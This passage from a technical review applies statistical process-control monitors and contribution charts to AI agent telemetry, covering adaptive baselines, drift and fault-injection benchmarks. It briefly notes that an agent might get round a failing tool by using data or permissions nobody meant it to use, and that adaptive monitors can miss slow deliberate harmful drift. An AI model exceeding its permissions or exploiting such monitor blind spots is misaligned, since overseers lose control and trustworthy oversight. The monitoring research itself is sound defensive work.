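*A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) applies contribution methods to a similar fault in the same plant, a change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water. The fault affects many of the 33 monitored variables, including the flows of the final product and the cooling water. Control performance recovers completely about 190 samples (nine and a half hours) later. The temperature of the incoming water isn't among the 33 variables, so even a perfect contribution plot could identify only its effects and the controller's reaction. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) describes a third case, in which the temperature of a feed varies and the controller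 adjusts a steam valve to steady the temperature downstream.

The delay between a fault and the response to it can help investigators find the fault. McNabb and Qin (2005), in *Fault Diagnosis in the Feedback-Invariant Subspace of Closed-Loop Systems*, show that feedback obscures the apparent source of a fault, and they look for the fault in the part of the measurements that feedback doesn't change. Their method requires at least one time delay in the plant or the controller, but no model of either. An agent has such a delay too, because it can't respond to an error until the tool returns it. The investigator should therefore start at the earliest abnormal step, when the error rate at (4, 1, 4) was still high and the number of calls was still ordinary. Recording the number of errors for each tool alongside the overall rate also helps, because later successes can't lower a count.

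Another option is to prevent the compensation. Bin Shams, Budman and Duever detected three hard-to-see faults in the Tennessee Eastman process sooner by retuning the relevant controller, though this made control performance worse. The equivalent test for an agent is to rerun the task in a sandbox without the alternative tool. The rerun will probably fail, but the failure will occur at the search tool.

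Li, Alcala and colleagues (2011), in *Generalized Reconstruction-Based Contributions for Output-Relevant Fault Diagnosis*, observe that many alarms from component models aren't followed by worse product quality, partly because the plant's controllers compensate. They therefore diagnose the faults that affect quality. A correct final answer from an agent is less reassuring than good product quality from a plant. A controller can only move its valve, but an agent might get round a failing tool by using data or permissions that nobody meant it to use.

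### What an updating baseline does to the explanation

The obvious remedy for an ageing baseline is to update it after every session, as Shukla's monitor does with its running estimates. An exponentially weighted mean moves a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new session:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\mathbf{x}$$

Suppose α is 0.1 and the covariance stays fixed. From some day on, every session uses three standard deviations more tokens than the original average but is otherwise average. After n updates, the gap between the sessions and the baseline is 3 × 0.9ⁿ standard deviations, so T² is 31.2 × 0.81ⁿ.

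| Updates since the shift | Baseline mean for tokens | T² if the shift continues | T² if tokens return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 25.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 10.9 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 3.8 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 0.5 | 24.0 |

The alarms stop after five updates, even if nobody has fixed the problem. After ten updates, T² has fallen to 3.8. If a developer then fixes the bug and the token count returns to normal, T² jumps to 13.2 and the monitor raises a new alarm. The contribution chart attributes all of it to the token count, with a negative deviation, so the explanation is "too few tokens". This describes the calculation accurately, but the flagged session is the first healthy one after a run of faulty ones.

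*Monitoring nonstationary processes based on recursive cointegration analysis and elastic weight consolidation* (2021) describes a related problem in industrial monitoring, where a component model that keeps updating performs worse when the plant returns to an earlier way of operating. The paper calls this "catastrophic forgetting", a term from neural networks for losing old knowledge during new training. It proposes preserving the parameters that mattered most for earlier operation while the rest continue to adapt.

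Updating the covariance as well removes the misleading alarm, because the mixture of old and new sessions inflates the variance of tokens to about three times its former value after ten updates. A session that continues the shift then has a T² of 0.5, and one that returns to normal has a T² of only 1.6. But a session three standard deviations above the updated token mean would have a T² of only 3.9 and also raise no alarm. With a weight of 0.1, the covariance is also estimated from the equivalent of only 19 sessions, so even without a shift the limit should be much closer to the 18 calculated earlier for twenty sessions than to 11.3.

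Some monitors update only on sessions that raise no alarm. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) describes a moving-window scheme that skips observations classed as faults and refits the model only when a normal observation contains new information. Skipping alarmed sessions protects the baseline from sudden faults but also stops it from adapting to a legitimate release. In the earlier release, which raised token use by two standard deviations, only 26% of sessions stay below the limit. These sessions mostly used few tokens for their number of calls and duration, so averaging them would understate the change.

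### Component models with changing loadings

A monitor based on principal components can also refit its components, either on a moving window of recent sessions or recursively, by combining the old model with each new observation. Refitting changes the loadings, so contributions from different dates are no longer comparable.

Suppose that a new prompt makes the agent's output vary more. On the original scale, the variance of tokens rises from 1 to 1.8, while the means and all the correlations stay the same. The loadings of the first component change from 0.577 for each variable to 0.5 for calls, 0.707 for tokens and 0.5 for duration. A session at (1, 4, 1) now gives different results:

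| Model | Calls | Tokens | Duration | Q | 99% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new prompt | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.84 |
| After the new prompt | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 3.3 | about 2.25 |

The token contribution to Q falls from 67% to 50%, although the two sessions have identical measurements. Someone who charts this contribution from month to month would see a false improvement. If the software also standardizes the variables again, the token value itself changes from 4 to 3.0.

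To compare contributions over time, an investigator has to recalculate them all with the same model. This requires each session's original measurements and a saved copy of the model's means, scaling, loadings and limits, so a dashboard that stores only the finished contributions isn't enough.

The changes in the model are also informative. Wang, Krüger and Irwin (2005), in *Process Fault Diagnosis Using Recursive Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, chart the difference between successive versions of the matrix that reconstructs the variables from the retained components:

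$$\Delta\mathbf{D}=\mathbf{P}_{\text{new}}\mathbf{P}_{\text{new}}^{\top}-\mathbf{P}_{\text{old}}\mathbf{P}_{\text{old}}^{\top}$$

This matrix is easier to compare than the loadings, because the loadings of a component can all change sign without the model changing. In the example, the matrix's largest change is +0.17, in the diagonal entry for tokens, while the entries for calls and duration change by −0.08. The comparison correctly identifies the variable whose behaviour changed and doesn't depend on any single session.

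Wang and colleagues tested the chart on a simulated oil-refining unit with 23 variables. A 1% reduction in catalyst flow began after 950 minutes, and the largest changes in the matrix involved the catalyst level in a standpipe in combination with five other variables. They consider this correct because the fault directly affects that level. However, the test covered one simulated fault, and the full chart has 276 bars. They also recommend calculating each new statistic with the previous model. In the example with tokens three standard deviations high, updating the mean first would lower the initial T² from 31.2 to 25.2.

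### Agents that learn from memory

An agent with a memory can change a little in every session, not just when a new version is released. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five such agents, each a language model with a store of questions and answers. Forty of the fifty questions had fixed answers, and the other ten, like questions about the weather, had answers that changed from time to time. Each agent started with a different part of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the other agents. On the changing questions, agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy, the level of chance, while agents that prioritized recent memories did much better.

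Helm and colleagues summarized all the agents' answers in each round as a single number and set control limits around it. When they calculated the limits from rounds 100 to 300 and then kept them fixed, the monitor raised repeated false alarms as the agents continued to learn. When they recalculated the limits from the latest 200 rounds, the number mostly stayed within them. In this simulation, an agent would have triggered no alarms under the fixed baseline only if it had stopped learning about changes in the world.

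Helm and colleagues prove that, with adaptive limits, a sudden, lasting shift can raise extra alarms only until it fills the window. The proof assumes readings that are independent and come from the same distribution. Once the window is full, every reading in the comparison has shifted, and the alarm rate returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. They also found that adaptive monitoring can miss deliberate harmful change when the change is slow enough.

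They conjecture that this trade-off is general, so that no monitor can tolerate legitimate learning and also detect every harmful drift, but they have proved this only for the kinds of fixed and adaptive charts they studied. They also acknowledge that their simulation doesn't meet the assumption that readings are independent and come from one distribution. Their monitor uses the agents' answers instead of telemetry, and its single number can't show which agent changed, let alone which variable.

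### A frozen reference beside the adaptive one

An operator can keep both a frozen baseline, which stays as it was on a known date, and an adaptive one, which follows recent sessions, and compare the results. The table continues the example in which tokens are three standard deviations high, now ten updates after the shift, with the covariance held fixed.

| Session | T², frozen | T², adaptive | Interpretation |
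|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 0) | 31.2 | 3.8 | A lasting change that the adaptive baseline has mostly absorbed |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 13.2 | A return to earlier behaviour |
| (3, 3, 0) | 34.6 | 25.3 | A new departure on top of the lasting change |

The frozen reference prevents a return to normal from being explained as "too few tokens". The adaptive baseline better explains the last row, where a fault has added three standard deviations of calls. Removing calls lowers T² the most with the adaptive baseline, by 22.3, which correctly identifies the affected variable, whereas removing duration lowers it the most with the frozen reference, by 24.6.

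*Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for agents in production, uses a similar safeguard when it adapts. It compares prompts with anchor texts that represent wanted and unwanted behaviour, and users label its alerts as right or wrong. Before adopting anchors revised using those labels, it runs the same evaluation on the original and revised sets.

The main drawback of a frozen reference is that it keeps raising alarms after every legitimate change until someone replaces it. The replacement can include a lasting fault as normal behavior, so the operator should record who approved it and on what evidence.

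A graded response can reduce the work. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for controlling the risks of AI agents, requires human review when drift exceeds its threshold by up to 50%. It takes the agent out of service only if the drift is larger or the first warning stays unresolved for too long. However, a drift threshold is easy to set too low. The framework measures drift by comparing the latest 100 runs with 500 validated runs. A threshold set by splitting the 500 into halves flagged an unchanged agent in about 90% of tests instead of the intended 5%, because it underestimated how much an average of 100 runs varies.

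### Versions and recorded changes

An operator who knows when a release took place can start a new baseline on that date. Under the strictest approach, described in *Recursive Governance*, the operator suspends the agent when a provider releases a new model version, discards its baseline and recent monitoring data, and reinstates the agent only after it passes a new validation. The new baseline needs at least 500 runs for the riskiest agents, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest. This procedure keeps the monitor from comparing one version with another, but it takes a working agent out of use, and an unannounced update doesn't trigger it.

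Boonkhao, Mothayakul and colleagues (2024), in *Time-varying Multivariate Statistical Process Control for Solar Photovoltaic Monitoring*, show how little data each baseline gets when every known condition has its own. Their solar plant behaves differently at each time of day, so they fitted a separate component model for every second, or 86,400 models. Each had seven variables and only twelve days of data. They kept one component, which gave a 95% limit of 5.24. A T² on all seven variables would have needed a limit of about 81, compared with 14 for a known baseline, and would have detected very little.

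When an agent has frequent releases, its operator can reduce the data needed after each one by re-estimating only the mean and keeping the old covariance. If that covariance is well known and still holds, twenty sessions of the new version give a 99% limit of 11.9 for a new session, because only the uncertainty of the mean has to be added. Re-estimating the covariance from the same twenty sessions would raise the limit to 18. Keeping the old covariance assumes that the release left the variances and correlations unchanged, which the operator should check once enough sessions are available.

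A log of changes takes less work than any of these. It should show when the model, prompt, tools, memory or recording software changed, including changes that nobody expected to matter. If an alarm begins within an hour of a prompt change, that change is an obvious candidate for the cause. But a team that changes something every day will find a recent change before every alarm, so close timing is only a reason to run the old version again.

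### Alarms on the covariance itself

A release can also change how the variables move together without changing their averages. Suppose a new prompt makes the agent summarize every result at a similar length, so that the correlation of tokens with calls and with duration falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while all means and variances stay the same. The average T² then rises from 3 to 5.5, and about one session in nine raises an alarm. A contribution method will name a variable for each alarm. Most of the explanations will involve tokens, with the count too high in about as many sessions as it is too low. This mix suggests that a relation has weakened, since a shift in the average would push most of the deviations the same way.

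A monitor can test for this directly by comparing the covariance matrix **S** of the latest n sessions with the baseline:

$$L=n\left[\operatorname{tr}(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{S})-\ln\frac{|\mathbf{S}|}{|\boldsymbol{\Sigma}|}-p\right]$$

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and the vertical bars denote determinants. L is zero when the two matrices are equal. With a known baseline and a reasonably large window, L approximately follows a chi-square distribution with p(p + 1)/2 degrees of freedom. Three variables give six degrees of freedom and a 99% limit of 16.8. If the correlations in a window of fifty sessions exactly match the new correlations, L is 71.

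The explanation then consists of the entries that changed, here the correlations of tokens with calls and with duration. Both involve tokens, which suggests looking there first. The test needs a whole window of sessions, so it can't explain an alarm on the day it occurs. It also needs more data as features are added. Twenty features have 210 variances and covariances, and L can't be calculated from a window of twenty sessions or fewer.

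## Testing whether the explanations are right

A contribution chart looks equally convincing whether it is right or wrong, so an operator should test an explanation method before relying on it. The test depends on which standard of faithfulness the explanation has to meet. The operator can use arithmetic to check that it describes the statistic correctly. Checking that it names the variable that departed from normal requires sessions in which someone has changed a known variable. Checking that it leads to the cause requires agents in which someone has produced a known failure.

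### Checking the calculation

Shapley values and the terms of a Mason-Young-Tracy decomposition should add up to T², and squared residuals should add up to Q. At (1, 4, 1), the Shapley values should total 34.6, or 31.6 if the software averages over healthy sessions instead of inserting means.

The falls in T² from removing each variable don't have to add up to the total T², so the operator has to check them one at a time. Recalculating T² from calls and duration alone gives 1.1, a fall of 33.5, which matches the formula. This check catches the easy mistake of deleting the token row and column from the inverse covariance matrix instead of from the covariance matrix. That mistake sets tokens to their mean instead of removing them, and gives a fall of 30.8.

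Checking only that the contributions add up to T² is a weak test, since a program that gave each of the three variables a third of T² would pass it. Even a method that passes both checks may point to the wrong source. Extra tokens and wiped counters can both produce the record (1, 4, 1), and correct arithmetic gives the same contributions in either case.

### Altering recorded sessions

To test whether the contributions identify the variable that departed from the baseline, the operator takes healthy sessions that were not used to fit the baseline, changes one variable in each by a known amount, and recalculates the contributions. The hit rate is the share of altered sessions in which the changed variable ranks first, or in the top three. It should count only sessions that raise an alarm, because the others need no explanation. With twenty variables, guessing gives a hit rate of 5% for first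 place and 15% for the top three. If a method has a hit rate of 80% over 200 counted sessions, the 95% confidence interval is about 5.5 percentage points either way.

The result depends on the size and direction of the change. For the running example, the table shows how often tokens rank above calls after a change to the token count. It covers all sessions, whether or not they raise an alarm, and compares two rankings, one by each variable's distance from its own mean and the other by how much T² falls when that variable is removed.

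| Change to tokens, in standard deviations | Distance from own mean | Fall in T² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 upwards | 68% | 80% |
| 2 upwards | 85% | 97% |
| 3 upwards | 94% | over 99% |
| 2 further from the mean | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2 back towards the mean, or past it | 71% | 95% |

The last two rows show how a tester can unintentionally favour a method. The simple ranking looks perfect if every alteration pushes the variable further from its mean, but it does much worse if the alterations also include lost counts in large sessions, because the faulty variable may then end up near its mean.

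The accuracy of the rankings also depends on how correlated the features are. With correlations of 0.2 instead of 0.8, both rankings are right in about 86% of sessions after an upward change of two standard deviations. Because the correlations in recorded sessions are fixed, an operator can report separate hit rates for features that are easy and hard to predict from the others, or simulate sessions from a different covariance matrix.

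The test should also include sessions with two or three altered variables, because a test with only single faults would miss errors like the one at (4, 1, 4). There, calls and duration had both departed from normal, but removing tokens lowered T² the most.

### A comparison that favoured the simplest method

Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017), in *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, compared four diagnosis methods over a wider range of conditions than most earlier studies. They simulated 100 observations of 10, 100 or 1,000 variables, with three levels of correlation, and altered one to three variables at a time. Their PCA models used either one component or enough to explain 75% of the variance. The methods were ordinary contribution plots, reconstruction-based contributions (RBC), oMEDA, which works from the components'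 scores, and each variable's squared standardized value.

The squared values did best in most cases. Contribution plots and RBC were better only for Q when there were as many variables as observations. Data from a simulated yeast fermentation showed the same pattern. In traffic data from a computer network, the squared values, contribution plots and RBC performed about equally well. Fuentes-García and colleagues therefore recommend detecting anomalies with the multivariate statistics and diagnosing them one variable at a time, much as Van den Kerkhof and colleagues do.

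The way they created anomalies favours that conclusion. They moved all the altered variables to the same distance from their means, kept each on its original side, and chose the distance so that T² or Q reached twice its limit. The altered variables were therefore always far from their means, as in the fourth row of the table. Their anomalies could not include a lost count that leaves a large session with an average number of tokens. The researchers caution that their anomalies may not cover every type of failure.

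Their score divides the average absolute contribution of the altered variables by the average for the unaltered ones, so it isn't a hit rate either. At (1, 4, 1), this ratio is 16 for the squared values and 4 for the RBCs for Q. At (3, 0, 3), where part of the token count was lost, it is 0 for the squared values and still 4 for the RBCs. The ratio can also be high when the ranking is wrong. If the altered variable contributes 5, one healthy variable contributes 10 and eight others contribute nothing, the ratio is 4.5, even though a healthy variable ranks first.

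### Limits for single contributions

A chart of contributions needs a scale that shows which bars are unusually long. For Shapley values with absent variables at their means, the average in healthy sessions is easy to work out. Each contribution is the variable's deviation times its entry in **g**, and for a known baseline

$$\operatorname{E}[\phi_j]=\sum_{k}\omega_{jk}\,\sigma_{kj}=1,\qquad \operatorname{Var}[\phi_j]=1+\frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

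Each variable's average contribution is a diagonal entry of the product of the covariance matrix and its inverse, so it equals 1. If the data are normal, the variance of a contribution increases with R², the share of the variable's variance that the other variables predict. The contributions of strongly correlated variables therefore vary more, so a single limit for all variables would be wrong even though the averages are equal.

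| Variable | Standard deviation of its contribution | Upper 99% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated with the others | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| Any of the three in the running example | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Either of two features with a correlation of 0.99 | 7.2 | about 25 |

At (1, 4, 1), tokens contribute 43.1, above the limit of 9.1. For the two near-duplicates at (0.5, 0), the first feature contributes 12.6, below its limit of 25. T² raises an alarm in that session, but neither feature's contribution is unusual by itself. This is sensible because the data can't show which of the two features departed from normal.

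A limit on contributions doesn't remove smearing. Calls contribute −4.2 at (1, 4, 1), and fewer than one healthy session in 1,000 has a contribution that low. A two-sided limit would therefore flag calls, although nothing happened to them.

Contributions to Q don't have equal averages, so each variable's squared residual needs its own limit. If the residuals are normal, the 99% limit is 6.6 times the variable's average squared residual. In the running example, the limit is 0.88 for each variable, and the contributions of 1, 4 and 1 all exceed it.

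When the normal distribution fits badly, an operator can take the limits from healthy data. Forcina, Lepore and Paynabar (2026), in *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models*, do this for a monitor that tracks the coefficients of a regression, with T² and Q charts. They fit the model on one part of the healthy data and use the other part to find a high quantile of each coefficient's contribution. After an alarm, they look only at the contributions to the statistic that raised it. (A 99% limit needs plenty of data. With 100 healthy sessions, it rests on the one or two largest values.)

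In simulations, Forcina and colleagues changed one coefficient and scored how accurately it could be identified using the limits. The results were good with one input to the regression, but worse with three and five. With several inputs, accuracy was generally lowest for the smallest changes, highest for moderate ones, and lower again for the largest. Smearing probably explains the drop for the largest changes. A very large change also pushes the contributions of unchanged coefficients over their limits, which adds false positives even if the changed coefficient still ranks first.

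### Refitting the baseline

A method's ranking of the variables can also depend on which healthy sessions went into the baseline. To measure this, the operator randomly draws the same number of sessions from the baseline, with replacement, then refits the mean and covariance on this sample and recalculates the contributions for the flagged session. After repeating this 1,000 times, the operator can report how often each variable came first.

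For the two features with a correlation of 0.99, the first feature ranks first at (0.5, 0) by both its mean-based Shapley value and the fall in T². The ranking changes if the estimated means of both features rise by more than 0.25 standard deviations. This should happen in about 4% of repetitions with fifty baseline sessions and about 13% with twenty. A session at (0.25, −0.25) has the same gap between the features and almost the same T², 12.5, but either feature is equally likely to rank first, so an incident report should name the pair.

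If several sessions come from the same task or user, the operator should resample whole groups of them, because treating related sessions as independent makes the ranking look more stable than it is. The baseline also has to be large compared with the number of features. A resample of 25 sessions contains only about 16 different ones, so with twenty features the covariance matrix estimated from them has no inverse.

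A stable ranking isn't necessarily right. At (3, 0, 3), ranking by distance from the mean would put calls and duration ahead of tokens in almost every repetition, even though the fault was the lost tokens. If the whole baseline comes from an older version of the agent, every resample has the same error.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a related result for predictive models retrained with different random seeds. When two features are interchangeable, one good model may rely more on the first and another on the second. A ranking of the features by importance must then change from model to model, be wrong about at least one model, or report a tie. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging over many models and accepting ties between interchangeable features.

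The theorem doesn't apply directly to T², because refitting on the same sessions always gives the same covariance matrix. But resampling the sessions has a similar effect to changing the seed, and the advice about ties still applies.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

A better-known paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), studies whether a feature's contribution shows how the model's output would change if that feature changed slightly. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, so it does not rule out every contribution method. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its function were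 the whole model. SHAP, the best-known software method based on Shapley values, has both properties by definition. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the observation.

Suppose someone uses such a contribution to decide between two possible responses, for instance whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let the specificity be the worst-case probability of accepting the first response when it is true, and the sensitivity the worst-case probability of accepting the second when that is true. The theorem gives

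$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss does as well as these methods at inferring a model's local response from a contribution. The proof works because the methods also depend on how the model behaves far from the observation. For any local response and any contribution, one can construct a model that has both by changing the model only at distant points that the baseline distribution includes. The class of models must be flexible enough to contain the changed model, as neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

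Worst-case guarantees can be too pessimistic, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real models. They retrained ten neural networks on each dataset and compared the contributions with how the model's output changed when they varied one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Local methods, such as the model's slope, could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all the methods were about as good as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it.

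T² escapes the main theorem because the monitor uses one known formula, not an unknown member of a flexible class. The mean-based contribution even has an exact local meaning:

$$\phi_j=\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{2}\,\frac{\partial T^2}{\partial x_j}$$

Moving a variable slightly further from its mean raises T² if its contribution is positive and lowers T² if its contribution is negative. Software that averages over healthy sessions subtracts 1 from every contribution, so contributions between 0 and 1 become negative even though the same move still raises T².

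A variable that contributes zero can still affect T². At (3, 0, 3), tokens contribute zero, but raising them to 1 would lower T² from 34.6 to 19.6. An investigator can learn this by recalculating T², the kind of direct check that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

The theorem matters more for monitors based on neural networks, such as the one in *LumiMAS*, if someone explains their alarms with SHAP. It doesn't cover the falls in T² or the RBCs, which are not complete. Shapley values with conditional expectations are not linear in the required sense, as they can give credit to a variable that the statistic ignores. Being outside the theorem is no evidence that a method works, of course. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

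### Injecting failures into live agents

To test whether an explanation identifies the cause, someone has to deliberately produce a failure in a working agent. This is harder than altering a recorded session because the agent's other measurements change in response.

Suppose a fault raises the agent's token count in the running example by three standard deviations. Changing only the token count in the record gives (1, 4, 1), and removing tokens lowers T² the most. In a live run, writing the extra tokens would also take time. If this adds 2.4 standard deviations to the duration, the session ends at (1, 4, 3.4).

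| Session | T² | Fall without calls | Fall without tokens | Fall without duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered record, (1, 4, 1) | 34.6 | 5.2 | 33.5 | 5.2 |
| Live fault, (1, 4, 3.4) | 34.2 | 18.1 | 14.5 | 4.8 |

Calls now rank first, even though they are the only variable that neither the fault nor the agent's response changed. A method could therefore pass every test on altered records and still mislead an investigator about a live failure.

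In a live test, the tester also needs to establish which variables the injected fault affected. The tester can estimate this by running the same tasks several times with and without the fault and taking the average difference in each variable. Comparing the runs step by step shows which variable changed first. The tester can then count how often a method ranks the variable that changed first at the top, and how often its ranking includes a variable that didn't change.

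A contribution chart can correctly identify an affected variable without identifying the cause. Researchers can test whether the chart helps investigators find the cause by giving one group the traces of failed runs with the chart and another group the traces alone, then comparing how often each group identifies the injected fault. A third group, given a chart that highlights a random variable, would show how much a wrong chart misleads investigators.

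Tools for injecting faults already exist. AgentChaos, for example, introduces faults into the traffic between an agent and its language model without changing the agent's code. Its developers report that its 65 fault configurations reduce the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by up to about 50 percentage points. Many injections will do much less damage, so the tester should record whether each fault took effect.

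Some failures can't be injected into a live run. Dubey gives the example of a fabricated answer, which the agent has to invent itself. A study of fabrication whose plan was fixed in advance needed at least ten cases but found only two in 55 episodes. Natural failures also differ from injected ones, so good results on injected faults don't guarantee good results on natural failures. Among runs without injected faults, Dubey's monitors ranked failed runs below healthy ones more often than above them, with an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.42.

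### Agent benchmarks that could serve

AgentTelemetry, a toolkit by Krishna Chaitanya Balusu with an accompanying 2026 benchmark paper, records agent activity through OpenTelemetry and checks for eight types of fault, including endless retries, agents that delegate in a circle, runaway cost, token-budget violations and unusual latency. According to its documentation, the toolkit detects all eight, but the documentation gives no false-alarm rate. Some fault types correspond closely to one variable. If the fault is unusual latency, for instance, a tester could label duration as the responsible feature. Other types, such as answers unsupported by the retrieved text, have no obvious counterpart among session totals.

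*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentTelemetry compares ways of recording telemetry and doesn't score methods of diagnosis. CatchBench scores diagnostic methods on 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. It tests whether a method can spot excessive permissions before a run, predict failure during it, and find the failing step or detect the failure afterwards. None of its nine scoreboards measures whether a method can identify which telemetry variable departed from normal.

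CatchBench includes faults that the researchers injected by editing recorded traces, not by causing failures in live agents. One kind of edit makes a step use an outdated version of a file, and the other removes information that a step depends on. The labels give the edited step and the kind of fault. In the first version, a simple rule found every fault by looking for an inconsistency that the editing had left in the trace. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the scores on these faults as diagnostics, not as evidence about the methods. A second version removes the inconsistency but has not yet passed all their checks.

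Altered telemetry can contain the same kind of shortcut. If a tester raises the number of output tokens but forgets to raise total tokens, a rule that checks whether the parts add up to the total will find the altered variable every time. The tester should recalculate every feature that depends on the altered one.

CatchBench also shows how session size can distort a comparison. In its coding tasks, failed runs tended to be shorter. Adding features that describe how steps depend on one another seemed to improve AUROC by 0.147 when the comparison model could use size only linearly. When that model could use size more flexibly, the difference was −0.005, with a confidence interval that included zero. A test of contributions should also compare sessions of similar length, because otherwise a method may score well just because the faults changed the length of the run.

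Two other benchmarks from 2026 come closer to testing diagnosis. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces AgentChaosBench, which injects faults at the boundaries of tools, language models, guardrails and agents, then removes the labels from the traces and scores the diagnosis. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests whether telemetry good enough to detect a failure is also good enough to locate its origin. It produces several views of the same run and scores answers about the component, event and stage where the fault began.

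| Benchmark or experiment | Faults | Labels | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTelemetry | Eight types | Produced automatically | Detection |
| CatchBench, natural failures | Failures in recorded runs | Failing step, or success and failure | Steps and detection |
| CatchBench, injected faults | Two kinds of edit to recorded traces | Edited step and kind of fault | Steps, kind of fault and detection |
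| *When Agentic Executions Fail* | Faults in tools, models, guardrails and agents | Injected fault | Diagnosis from the trace |
| *TelemetrySuffBench* | Faults with a known origin | Component, event and stage | Detection and location |
| Dubey | Faults injected into live agents | Type of fault and step where it began | Detection |

Dubey's experiments are the closest to a test of T² contributions on agents. They use Mahalanobis monitors, live agents and faults with a known starting point, but the results cover detection, not whether an explanation names the right variable. The hit rates for T² and Q contributions from Alcala and Qin, Takeishi, Pan and colleagues, and Van den Kerkhof and colleagues come from simulations and a car dataset, not agent telemetry. Someone may have run such a test on agents, but an operator can't assume that these hit rates hold for them. Dubey's design could measure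 hit rates on agents if it included a record of the variables that each injected fault changed.
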